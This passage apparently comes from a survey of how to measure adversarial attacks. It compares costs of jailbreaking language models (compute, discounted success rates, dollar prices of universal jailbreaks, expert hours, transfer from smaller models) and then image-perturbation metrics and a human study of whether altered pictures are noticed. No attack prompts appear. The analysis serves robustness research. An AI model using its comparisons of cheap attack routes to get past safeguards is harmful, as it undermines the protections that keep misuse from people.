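The main summary of the curve is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average computation per request at the first point where the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. Here it is 8.75 units, and the computation per success at that point is twice as high, 8.75 ÷ 0.5 = 17.5 units. If the attack never succeeds on half of the requests, the compute to 50% risk is infinite.

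The team tested ten models with up to 8 billion weights, using three kinds of attack and two collections of harmful requests. The table gives some of the results on the larger collection, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets:

| Model | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
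| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The gradient-based attack has success rates of 99% and 73% against the two Qwen2.5 models, but breaking the larger one takes 20 times as much computation. Most of that increase comes from the computation each step requires. The larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so it needs about 15 times as much computation per token.

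A sensible attacker would choose the templates anyway. The work factor depends on the attack that takes the least effort, just as robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack. By that standard, the larger Qwen2.5 model is only 2.8 times as hard to break as the smaller one.

Even the 2.8 is uncertain, because the operation count includes a judge model with 8 billion weights that checks every reply. Ten replies from the smallest model would take only about 3 trillion operations, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 trillion. An attacker who reads the replies themselves doesn't need to run a judge model.

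The extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to the rewriting and template attacks but less resistant to the gradient-based attack. The researchers suggest this is because the training used harmful requests in natural language, which look nothing like the prompts that a gradient search produces. The attack that took the least computation needed only about 16% more after the training. Protection also varied by topic. Under the template attack, requests about harassment took about five times as much computation as requests about cybercrime.

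Later training can also undo some of the earlier protection. For Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the attack that needed the least computation took 9.2 trillion operations before any safety training and 52.4 trillion after training on example conversations. Two further stages of training lowered this to 40.9 and then 25.7 trillion.

All these attacks are cheap in absolute terms. The gradient-based tests took up to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, each request costs about ten cents. A twentyfold difference in computation won't deter anybody at such prices, though larger commercial models may cost much more to attack. The study also left out adaptive attacks, which could be cheaper.

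### A success rate with a discount

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, put the attacker's effort into the success rate itself. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − c × (K/N)²

where K is the number of queries after the first, N is the most the attacker may use, and c sets the size of the penalty. The average score is the cost-discounted success rate. Menon and Cheng count queries because each one gives the owner another chance to notice the attack.

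They chose c = 0.2, so a success on the last permitted query still scores 0.8. They don't derive this value from any measured cost, and it can decide which attack looks best. For the language model Vicuna-7B, the published results also allow us to calculate the scores for c = 1:

| Attack | Ordinary success rate | Score with c = 0.2 | Score with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, up to 250 steps | 54.0% | 45.3% | 10.7% |
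| Repeated rewriting, up to 20 steps | 17.0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| A single rewording | 16.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |

The gradient-based attack is far ahead when c = 0.2 but falls behind the single rewording when c = 1. Repeated rewriting always used the full 20 steps in the experiment, so its discounted score was exactly 0.8 times its success rate on all three models tested. The discount therefore added no information about that attack.

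The discount also depends on the limit N. With c = 0.2, a success after 20 extra queries loses 20% of its score if the limit is 20, but about 0.1% if the limit is 250. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate alongside the discounted one. Reporting the number of queries would be even more useful, since readers could then apply their own discount.

### A price in dollars

Money is easier to compare with an attacker's budget. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), work done for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It defines this as a reusable technique that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area. The estimates cover five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

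The team assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 mostly public techniques. It tested each combination on eight requests per area, then tested those that worked on at least half of them on 24 more, and gave the remaining ones a full test of 72. An experienced tester also chose 500 combinations by hand. The price in the table is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found:

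| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Price of each | Found among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than about $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than about $14,000 | 0 |

The team spent about $3.65 per combination on Grok 4.5, and 6.3% of the combinations succeeded, so each success cost about $58 ($3.65 ÷ 0.063). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent about $5 per combination and 1.8% succeeded, so each success cost about $280.

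The price depends heavily on who is searching. The expert's choices succeeded 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If testing each combination had still cost $3.65, the price for Grok 4.5 would have fallen from $58 to about $5, plus the expert's pay. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because combinations that pass the first test go on to longer tests.

Dividing spending by successes gives the average price of many jailbreaks, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made another estimate, for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time. The attacker tries each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on 95 more, and stops at the first reliable jailbreak. The price is roughly

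cost per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tested per success

Suppose each request costs 5 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the quick test, and one in 50 of all combinations is universal. The attacker sends 8 requests to test each combination and 95 more if it passes, an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination. Finding a universal combination therefore costs an average of $0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44. Sending all 103 requests for every combination would cost about $258.

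The full formula also raises the price when the successful jailbreaks are variants of one idea. That correction is hard to justify, because an attacker who picks combinations at random will find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

The choice of method can change the price a lot. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, this estimate is $206, but FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 by dividing spending by successes. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest area by simple division but its most expensive by the other method, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing. However, the four models stayed in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

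The prices are probably too high, because the automatic judge missed 23.6% of the real successes in a sample of 600 replies. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, just above the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and usually fail. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology in any model. Jailbreaks can still reach the threshold, since ten of the expert's choices passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

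When a search finds no successful attacks, the cost per success can't be calculated directly, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule to estimate a minimum. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, so an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average to find one. Using this rule, they estimate that a successful attack would cost more than $14,200.

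That lower limit is rough, because it is the same for every model and area where the search found nothing. It also doesn't change when the attacker uses the quick test, which makes the other estimates about five to eleven times lower. An attacker who rejects bad combinations after eight requests should be able to get through 333 of them for much less than one who tests each on 103 requests.

The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Such attacks take more computation but may work better on the strongest models. The $14,200 figure therefore shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted one kind of cheap search, but not how much a capable attacker would have to spend.

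### Hours of expert work

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute has run since November 2023. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

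A 40-fold increase would turn ten minutes into almost seven hours. That is a big improvement for an owner who wants to stop casual misuse. But at $100 an hour, seven hours of work costs only $700, which many criminals could afford.

The rule for searches that find nothing also applies to hours of testing. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found no complete jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. If successes arrived at a constant average rate, we could be 95% confident that finding one takes an average of at least 1,700 ÷ 3, or about 570 hours. The assumption is doubtful because testers learn as they go, and one very skilled person may succeed where many others fail.

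Software can also replace some of the experts. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of July 2026* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, which succeeds more often than human testers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. An attacker with a similar tool could replace hours of skilled work with computing time, so a work factor measured in expert hours would be out of date.

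### Attackers who want a profit

The cost of an attack matters most when the attacker compares it with what they stand to gain. Kireev and colleagues model two such attackers for tables of data, such as records of card payments. Each change to a record has a price, and the prices add up. A cost-bounded attacker goes ahead if the total is within a fixed budget. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if

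gain − cost ≥ the smallest profit worth having

An attacker's gain can also account for the risk of getting caught. For example, a 10% chance of losing $500 reduces the expected gain by $50.

A lower success rate need not mean a much lower profit. Suppose a fraudster has eight payments of $50 and two of $2,000, and it costs $30 to disguise each one. One possible defence raises the cost of every disguise to $60, and another stops only the two large payments:

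| Defence | Successful payments | Success rate | Fraudster's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | $4,100 |
| Every disguise costs $60 | 2 | 20% | $3,880 |
| Both large payments blocked | 8 | 80% | $160 |

Raising the cost of every disguise cuts the success rate by 80 percentage points but the profit by only about 5%, whereas blocking the large payments removes almost all the profit but leaves a success rate of 80%. Kireev and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. Training that weighted every record equally could make a model weaker against attackers who cared about profit, while training that accounted for the attacker's gains worked against both those attackers and ones who didn't care about profit.

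The owner usually doesn't know exactly what an attacker pays, but only needs a lower limit. If a model withstands an attacker who can change the recorded device for $10, it also withstands one who has to pay $15 for the same change.

Training against realistic attacker costs can work better than training against a standard pixel-style budget. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) used such costs to train models built from many decision trees. The best model was 10.6 times as costly to evade as a normally trained one. The approach also gave stronger protection, higher accuracy and fewer false alarms than an earlier method that used the ℓ∞ distance.

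### What each side spends

With a good cipher, the owner spends almost nothing to encrypt a message and the attacker would need an enormous amount of computation to read it. Machine learning often works the other way round. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, compares the time it takes to train a model with the time the model survives under attack:

spending ratio = training time ÷ average time until an attack succeeds

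If training a model takes ten hours and an attack succeeds after half a second on average, the ratio of training time to attack time is 72,000, so the attacker could successfully attack 72,000 pictures, one after another, in the time it took to train the model. Meyers uses this ratio to reject weak designs early. Meyers also found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so doubling the work only doubles the time, and that this gives them an advantage over defenders.

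Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training Llama 7B took about 4 × 10²² operations. The most compute-intensive attack on the Qwen2.5 model of similar size used about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, about 100 million times fewer than the training took.

But most of a language model's training makes it useful, and the owner would have paid for that even without attackers. A fairer comparison would count only the extra training for protection. The ratio also compares one training run with one successful attack, although the owner's model may answer billions of legitimate queries and the attacker may have to start again for every target.

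Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) ask in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* when the extra spending is worthwhile for the owner. They write that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. Standard adversarial training increases computation only about tenfold.

Their model adds the cost of protection to the earlier break-even rule, which compared only the accuracy gained on attacked inputs with the accuracy lost on honest ones. It assumes that attacks always fool an ordinary system and never fool a robust one, and that all errors cost the same. Let A be the ordinary system's accuracy, p the share of inputs that attackers have altered, z the accuracy lost to protection and D the extra cost of protection per prediction. Protection then pays when

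cost of an error > D ÷ (A × p − z)

Suppose protection costs $100,000, or one cent for each of 10 million predictions. With A = 95%, p = 1% and z = 0.5 percentage points, the owner gains if an error costs more than about $2.22. If protection lowers accuracy by 0.95 points or more, the owner can't gain even if protection is free. The attacker's costs affect p, because a profit-seeking attacker who expects to lose money won't attack.

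Some defences try to make attacks take longer. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) describes a defence that runs each picture through a 100-step process before classifying it, and presents the longer attack time as an advantage. But the system's owner has to run the same process on every legitimate picture. If there are a million of these for each attack, the owner may well use more computing time than the attacker.

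### Is a higher cost as good as a lower success rate?

*Risk Under Pressure* argues that making attacks expensive could be as effective as lowering their success rate. The arithmetic supports this for an attacker who pays for every attempt, since an attack that costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time costs $100 per success, the same as one that costs $10 and succeeds 10% of the time.

If something other than money limits the attacker, the attack with the 10% success rate is more dangerous than the one with the 1% rate. For example, if the owner blocks an account after 50 attempts, the first attack will have succeeded five times on average and the second 0.5 times. A rich attacker, or one using stolen computers, would also prefer the 10% attack.

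Attack costs also fall over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a twentyfold increase in the attacker's costs would disappear in less than nine years. A better search method could remove it at once, as the difference between random and expert search suggests. Success rates can also rise as attacks improve, so defenders can't rely on either number permanently.

The argument is weakest when attackers can share what they find. A universal jailbreak is expensive to discover but may cost almost nothing to copy:

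cost per use = cost of the search ÷ number of uses + cost of running it once

If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the search works out to $14.20 each. A high search cost therefore protects the owner mainly against the first attacker, while a low success rate affects everyone who copies the method. Owners can block a jailbreak once it becomes public, so Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of published prompts to work less well. However, they found the underlying ideas often still work in a new form.

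Attackers can also save computation by building their prompts on a smaller model than the one they are attacking. In *Risk Under Pressure*, prompts built with the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times as large. More computation did not raise the rate much further.

An attacker may be able to switch to another company's model. In discussing its own results, FAR.AI points out that someone refused by Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, where a universal jailbreak cost about $58. Raising the cost of attacking one model protects its owner's reputation, but it protects the public only if the alternatives are also hard to break or much less capable.

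Raising the cost of an attack is a good defence against fraudsters who must pay for each attempt and can make only a modest profit, but a poor one against somebody who needs a single answer about a weapon and doesn't care about profit. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating that covers more than cost. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it would grade a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that is expensive to discover but that anyone can then copy could rank as more serious than a cheap one that works on one mild request.

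## Measuring whether a change to an image can be noticed

An attack that needs few resources and fools the classifier every time can still fail if someone looks at the image and sees signs of tampering. Attackers therefore also care about imperceptibility, the degree to which people fail to notice a change.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a definition that experimenters can test. People look at pictures one at a time and rate how real or altered each one seems. For a chosen tolerance Δ, a change is imperceptible if

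|average rating of altered pictures − average rating of originals| ≤ Δ

The definition compares altered pictures with the collection they came from, not with an ideal photograph. Many older photographs have poor lighting or strange colours, so an altered picture that looks equally strange still meets the definition.

A large change can go unnoticed, and a small one can change what a picture shows. These four changes to a photograph of a cat separate imperceptibility from the properties that people often confuse with it:

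| Change | Small pixel distance? | Still a cat? | Looks natural? | Goes unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole picture sideways by one pixel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draw a thick black line across the background | No | Yes | No | No |
| Swap in another photograph of the same cat | No | Yes | Yes | Only without the original |
| Tip a very blurry cat towards looking like a dog | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

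People are more likely to notice a change to an image when they can compare it with the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* therefore separates indistinguishable changes, which nobody can detect even by comparison, from non-suspicious inputs, which only have to look real on their own. The ratings in SCOOTER are closer to a test of whether an image is non-suspicious, because participants may never see the original.

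The attack success rate depends only on the classifier's answer, so it doesn't measure whether people notice the change. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 90% of pictures but people spot 80% of its changes, while attack B fools it on 40% and people spot 10%. If the classifier's failures and people's failures are independent, A gets past both on 90% × 20%, or 18%, of pictures, and B on 40% × 90%, or 36%. An attacker who has to fool both should choose B, even though its attack success rate is less than half of A's.

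### Formulas in place of human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most papers calculate a stand-in. The simplest are the pixel distances used to set the attacker's budget. A close relative is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which engineers use to measure the damage from image compression:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared change)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher number means a smaller change. In the four-pixel picture from the discussion of threat models, the values change by +6, 0, −8 and 0. The mean squared change is (36 + 0 + 64 + 0)/4 = 25, so the PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(65,025/25), or about 34.2 decibels. If an attacker moves every value by 8 levels, the mean squared change is 64 and the PSNR is about 30.1 decibels, which is the lowest possible within a budget of 8/255.

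PSNR is the ℓ2 distance on a different scale, so it treats a change in a clear sky like the same change in a patch of grass. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, was designed to do better. It compares small patches of the two pictures and averages the results. If a patch has average brightness m and variance v before the change and m′ and v′ after it, and s is the covariance between the two versions, then

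SSIM = (2mm′ + 6.5)/(m² + m′² + 6.5) × (2s + 58.5)/(v + v′ + 58.5)

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical patches score 1. The constants prevent division by zero, and the values given here are for brightness from 0 to 255.

Here are three changes to a patch with an average brightness of 120. Each moves every pixel by exactly 8 levels, so the PSNR is always 30.1:

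| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 8 | 0.998 |
| Raise half the pixels by 8 and lower the rest by 8, in a perfectly flat patch | 0.48 |
| The same speckle in a patch with strong texture (variance 1,600) | 0.98 |

SSIM heavily penalises speckle on a flat surface, where people see it most easily, and hardly penalises it in a busy texture that hides it.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network to compare two pictures. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) describes one version of the calculation. Both pictures pass through the same fixed network, and LPIPS is the sum of the squared differences between the normalised and weighted features that the network computes for each. Identical pictures score 0, and a higher score means a larger difference. Using LPIPS in this field is somewhat circular, because it relies on the same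 kind of network whose weaknesses the researchers are trying to measure.

Colour difference needs a scale on which equal steps look about equally large. The CIELAB colour space was designed for this. It describes a colour by its lightness L\*, its position between green and red, a\*, and its position between blue and yellow, b\*. The simplest colour difference is the straight-line distance:

colour difference = √(change in L\*² + change in a\*² + change in b\*²)

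A change of 3 in lightness and 4 in a\* gives a difference of 5. When working in this colour space, *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes only a\* and b\*, because people are less likely to notice a colour shift that doesn't change the brightness.

### The same budget can look very different

The one-pixel shift shows how badly pixel distances can mislead. In a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels whose left half has brightness 50 and right half 200, moving the edge one pixel to the right changes one column of 32 pixels by 150 levels each. The ℓ2 distance is 150 × √32, or about 849 levels, while changing all 1,024 pixels by 8 levels gives a distance of only 256. The shift also has the worse PSNR, 19.7 decibels against 30.1, although hardly anybody would notice it.

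In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020), Döttling, Grosse and colleagues argue that no single distance covers every change that people miss, since these include small shifts and rotations as well as altered pixels. They also prove that not knowing which distance an attacker will use can be a serious problem for a model's owner. In a simplified version of their example, each input contains the correct answer encrypted three times, each with a different very long key, and the attacker can tamper with one of the three copies. A model with room for all three keys can decrypt every copy and take a majority vote. A model with room for only one key is safe if its owner knows in advance which copies the attacker can't touch and gives it the key to one of them. If the attacker chooses after training, they can replace the one copy the model can read.

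The example is artificial, and nobody has shown that photographs behave this way. But it proves that a small model can be robust under a distance chosen in advance even when it can't be robust under one chosen later.

Even with the distance fixed, the budget alone is a poor guide to visibility. Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VEILLENS*, compared ways of altering street photographs so that an AI model can't work out where somebody took them. These are four of the methods, with averages over 100 photographs:

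| Method | Largest change to a value | Pixels changed | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur any text | about 87 levels | 0.5% | 47.66 | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| MM-PGD | limited to 8 levels | 61.3% | 45.51 | 0.989 | 0.035 |
| GeoShield | limited to 8 levels | 99.3% | 34.16 | 0.852 | 0.273 |
| VeilLens, which repaints revealing details | about 200 levels | 19.7% | 28.67 | 0.920 | 0.109 |

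MM-PGD and GeoShield had the same ℓ∞ limit, but GeoShield's LPIPS was 7.7 times as high. Jin and colleagues attribute this to GeoShield altering more pixels, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GeoShield also altered them more strongly. The PSNR figures imply that the typical change to an altered pixel was about 5 levels for GeoShield and less than 2 for MM-PGD.

Which method appears to do the most damage also depends on the measure. VeilLens has the worst PSNR, but GeoShield has the worst SSIM and LPIPS. Blurring text makes a far larger maximum change than GeoShield does, but it scores far better on every other measure.

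How an attack spreads its changes across an image also affects measured distortion. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examines attacks limited by the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. This limit allows a few very large changes. Capping each change at 4/255 cut the median LPIPS of one such attack by about 68%. The paper presents this as lower measured distortion and doesn't claim that people would fail to see the change.

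An LPIPS score means little without something familiar to compare it with. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its attack with two ordinary edits. The attack, at the usual limit of 8/255, had an average LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the same picture as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006, while the harmless edit of trimming two pixels from the edge and resizing scored 0.074, slightly more than the attack. The attack's change was still visible on close inspection in a minority of the pictures, and the paper does not claim that it is invisible.

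Larger budgets make it harder to claim that a change is invisible. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 216,000 altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images. It reports the distortion at three budgets and, in a related test on 1,000 pictures, how far an attack lowered the scores of detectors it had not been built on. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a generated picture as more likely to be generated than a real one.

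| Budget (ℓ∞) | LPIPS | SSIM | Average fall in detectors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 64.8% |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 78.7% |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 86.8% |

The first doubling of the budget gained the attacker about 14 points and the second about 8, while LPIPS rose by about the same amount each time. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these changes imperceptible, because LPIPS and SSIM measure the distance between images, not whether people can see the difference.

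More successful attacks appear to be more visible in these figures, as Guo and colleagues had suggested. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that this pattern across attacks comes from testing them all at the same budget. At 16/255, the basic attack PGD had an LPIPS of 0.155 and an average success rate of 32% over eight networks, only one of which it had been built on. The strongest attack, OPS, had an LPIPS of 0.293 and a success rate of 96%. PGD looks less visible mainly because it fails so often. The stronger attacks could match its 32% success rate with a much smaller budget, and at that budget they scored better than PGD on the measures of visibility.

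Comparing attacks at equal success rates is fairer, but an attacker who has already chosen an attack still faces a trade-off, because allowing larger changes to the image makes that attack both more successful and easier to see.

### 346 people look for alterations

Fazlija and colleagues tested the formulas and the attackers' claims against human judgement. They chose six attacks that don't limit pixel distance. Three recolour parts of the picture, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to redraw it. Earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible, but many had not measured image quality or had measured it only with formulas.

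The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 network and started from 2,966 photographs that it classified correctly. The 346 participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and tell altered pictures from real ones in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial examples from a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further pictures served as attention checks.

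An ordinary statistical test may find no difference between two groups simply because there were too few ratings. Fazlija and colleagues instead used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the two averages are close. They set the margin at 0.2 points, based on how much the average for real photographs varied in simulated samples of participants. If real photographs average 0.92, for example, an attack passes only if the ratings show with enough confidence that its pictures average between 0.72 and 1.12.

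All six attacks failed:

| Attack | Method | Attack success rate | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

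Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a change, but here they almost certainly can, because even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. NCF fooled the network most often and was the easiest to spot, while AdvPP fooled it least often and was the hardest to spot. A seventh attack, built without access to the target, also failed the test. It was about as hard to spot as AdvPP but succeeded on only 3.6% of pictures.

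In Fazlija and colleagues' table, the more successful attacks tended to be easier to see. Ranking the six attacks by success rate and by gap gives a correlation of about 0.71. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that success against the network is not correlated with imperceptibility, but with only six attacks, the correlation could be due to chance.

Harder-to-spot changes made participants more suspicious of everything, which the ratings of altered pictures alone would not have shown. Ratings of real photographs averaged around 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the experiments, but only 0.59 in the one with AdvPP and 0.72 in the one with ACA. Participants also took longer when the changes were harder to spot, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19.

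Participants surely noticed more than somebody scrolling through photographs on a phone would, because they had just read about common kinds of alteration and practised finding them, and half of the images they rated were altered. The network was also harder to fool than an ordinary one, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than in the original papers. Because none of the six attacks keeps within a pixel budget, the results don't settle whether people can see a change of 8/255.

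GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, did less well than people at rating the pictures, but it could rate a full set for about $4.90, while a study with people cost about $293. It recognised most of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but gave AdvPP's pictures an average of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people had given them −0.52. A newer model might do better.

The formulas did worst. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with the average human rating of each altered picture. A rank correlation of 1 means a formula put the pictures in the same order as people did, and 0 means no relation. The best formula overall, a learned measure called TOPIQ, had a correlation of 0.459 for SemAdv, 0.267 for DiffAttack, and between −0.057 and 0.135 for the other four attacks. When the team combined eight measures of quality, several of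 which compare whole collections of pictures, NCF ranked as the best attack, although people found its changes the most obvious.

These results are strong evidence against using a formula to claim that recoloured or redrawn pictures look unaltered. The formulas may be more reliable for faint noise, but a paper that reports only LPIPS has not shown that people can't see the image changes.

### Do attackers need to hide the change?

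A more basic objection is that many attackers have no reason to hide their changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* found no compelling case of a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original.

Some attackers don't need to hide their changes to an image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a strange border as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers design their images from scratch, so there is no original to resemble. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to a mask to unlock it doesn't care how the mask looks.

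The field's best-known example, a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, is also a weak reason to require that changes be hard to notice. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Even the best networks mislabel some ordinary pictures, so an attacker who can choose the picture may not need to change anything.

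Some attackers gain from being discreet, because they can deny what they did or keep using the same method for longer before anyone notices. But discretion is only a preference, so they can try a more visible change if a faint one fails. Even the maker of a fake news photograph, who has to fool human readers, only needs the picture to look real on its own. Readers have never seen the version without the adversarial noise, so the picture's LPIPS distance from that version is the wrong thing to measure.

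An owner who defends only against faint changes can therefore remain vulnerable to visible ones. The paper tested a network for reading handwritten digits whose defence nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget. When the attacker could change the background freely but not the digit, the network got 0% right. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six queries and without any knowledge of the network.

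This objection has a good reply, part of which appears in the same paper. Small budgets were meant to make testing practical, not to describe real attackers. If a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so a computer can score thousands of altered images without a person checking each one. This doesn't work for a mask or a cropped boxing match. Tests with small budgets also show whether a classifier is unstable, which is worth knowing even if no attacker would exploit it.

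Researchers had hoped that learning to defend against small changes to an image would help with harder problems. By 2018, the best defenses mostly worked by training models directly for the limit on the size of the change used in the test, and they did not seem to work against other kinds of attack. Testing with small changes is still a reasonable way to measure a model's stability, but a good result is weak evidence that the model is secure against an attacker who doesn't mind the changes being noticed.

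### Pictures that mislead people too

The reply depends on the label staying the same, which it doesn't always do. People also misclassify some altered pictures. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* notes that small perturbations can fool people who have limited time to look, an effect Elsayed and colleagues studied in 2018. Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at roughly 90%.

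Suppose an attack alters 1,000 pictures so that most people now see something else in 100 of them. A classifier that agrees with people on every altered picture will have a robust accuracy of at most 90%, because the test still uses the original labels. To score 100%, it would have to give those 100 pictures labels that most people no longer think are right. Fazlija and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an altered picture as an adversarial example only if the label people choose most often stays the same.

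The wide gap that Yang and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 classes suggests that a classifier could in principle be right even about altered pictures that people get wrong, so the human figure is not a mathematical limit. Some human errors may also be unrelated to the attack, since CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and people misread some of them unaltered. The best networks are still well below 90%, so they have a lot of room to improve before the human figure matters. Beyond that point, a higher score could mean that a network agrees more with the original labels but less with what people see.

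### Altering your own photographs

Attackers need to measure imperceptibility, and so do people who alter pictures to protect themselves. Somebody who posts a portrait online may worry that a stranger will use AI to turn it into a fake video. Vu and colleagues add a perturbation to the photograph so that a video generator produces distorted results. They limit the perturbation to 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

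Changing the photograph made the face in the generated video match it less closely. The similarity score fell from 0.721 to 0.448 with one generator, CogVideoX, and from 0.528 to 0.151 with another, DynamiCrafter. The person who posts the photograph wants friends to see a normal portrait, so the change has to be hard to notice. Most attackers have less reason to make their changes imperceptible. A spammer, for example, can accept an ugly picture.

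These users face the same trade-off as an attacker. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) tested protection against AI image editors at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Even the smallest budget noticeably disrupted the editing, and the photograph still looked good. At 16/255, the edited pictures lost every trace of the person's identity. The paper suggests a small budget for people who care most about appearance and a large one for people who prioritize protection.

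Protection doesn't always have to be invisible. Jin and colleagues' system repaints the details that give a location away, such as a street sign or a pub's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro could locate 14.6% of the repainted photographs to within half a kilometre, down from 40.2% of the originals. In a 25-person study, participants preferred the protected picture to the original in 70.7% of responses. They were willing to accept a different sign in the background as long as the photograph was still worth sharing.

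These users are still attackers in the technical sense, because they make somebody else's AI system fail. Like a criminal who fools a classifier, they alter the input, and imperceptibility is a measure for anyone who does that, whatever their motive.

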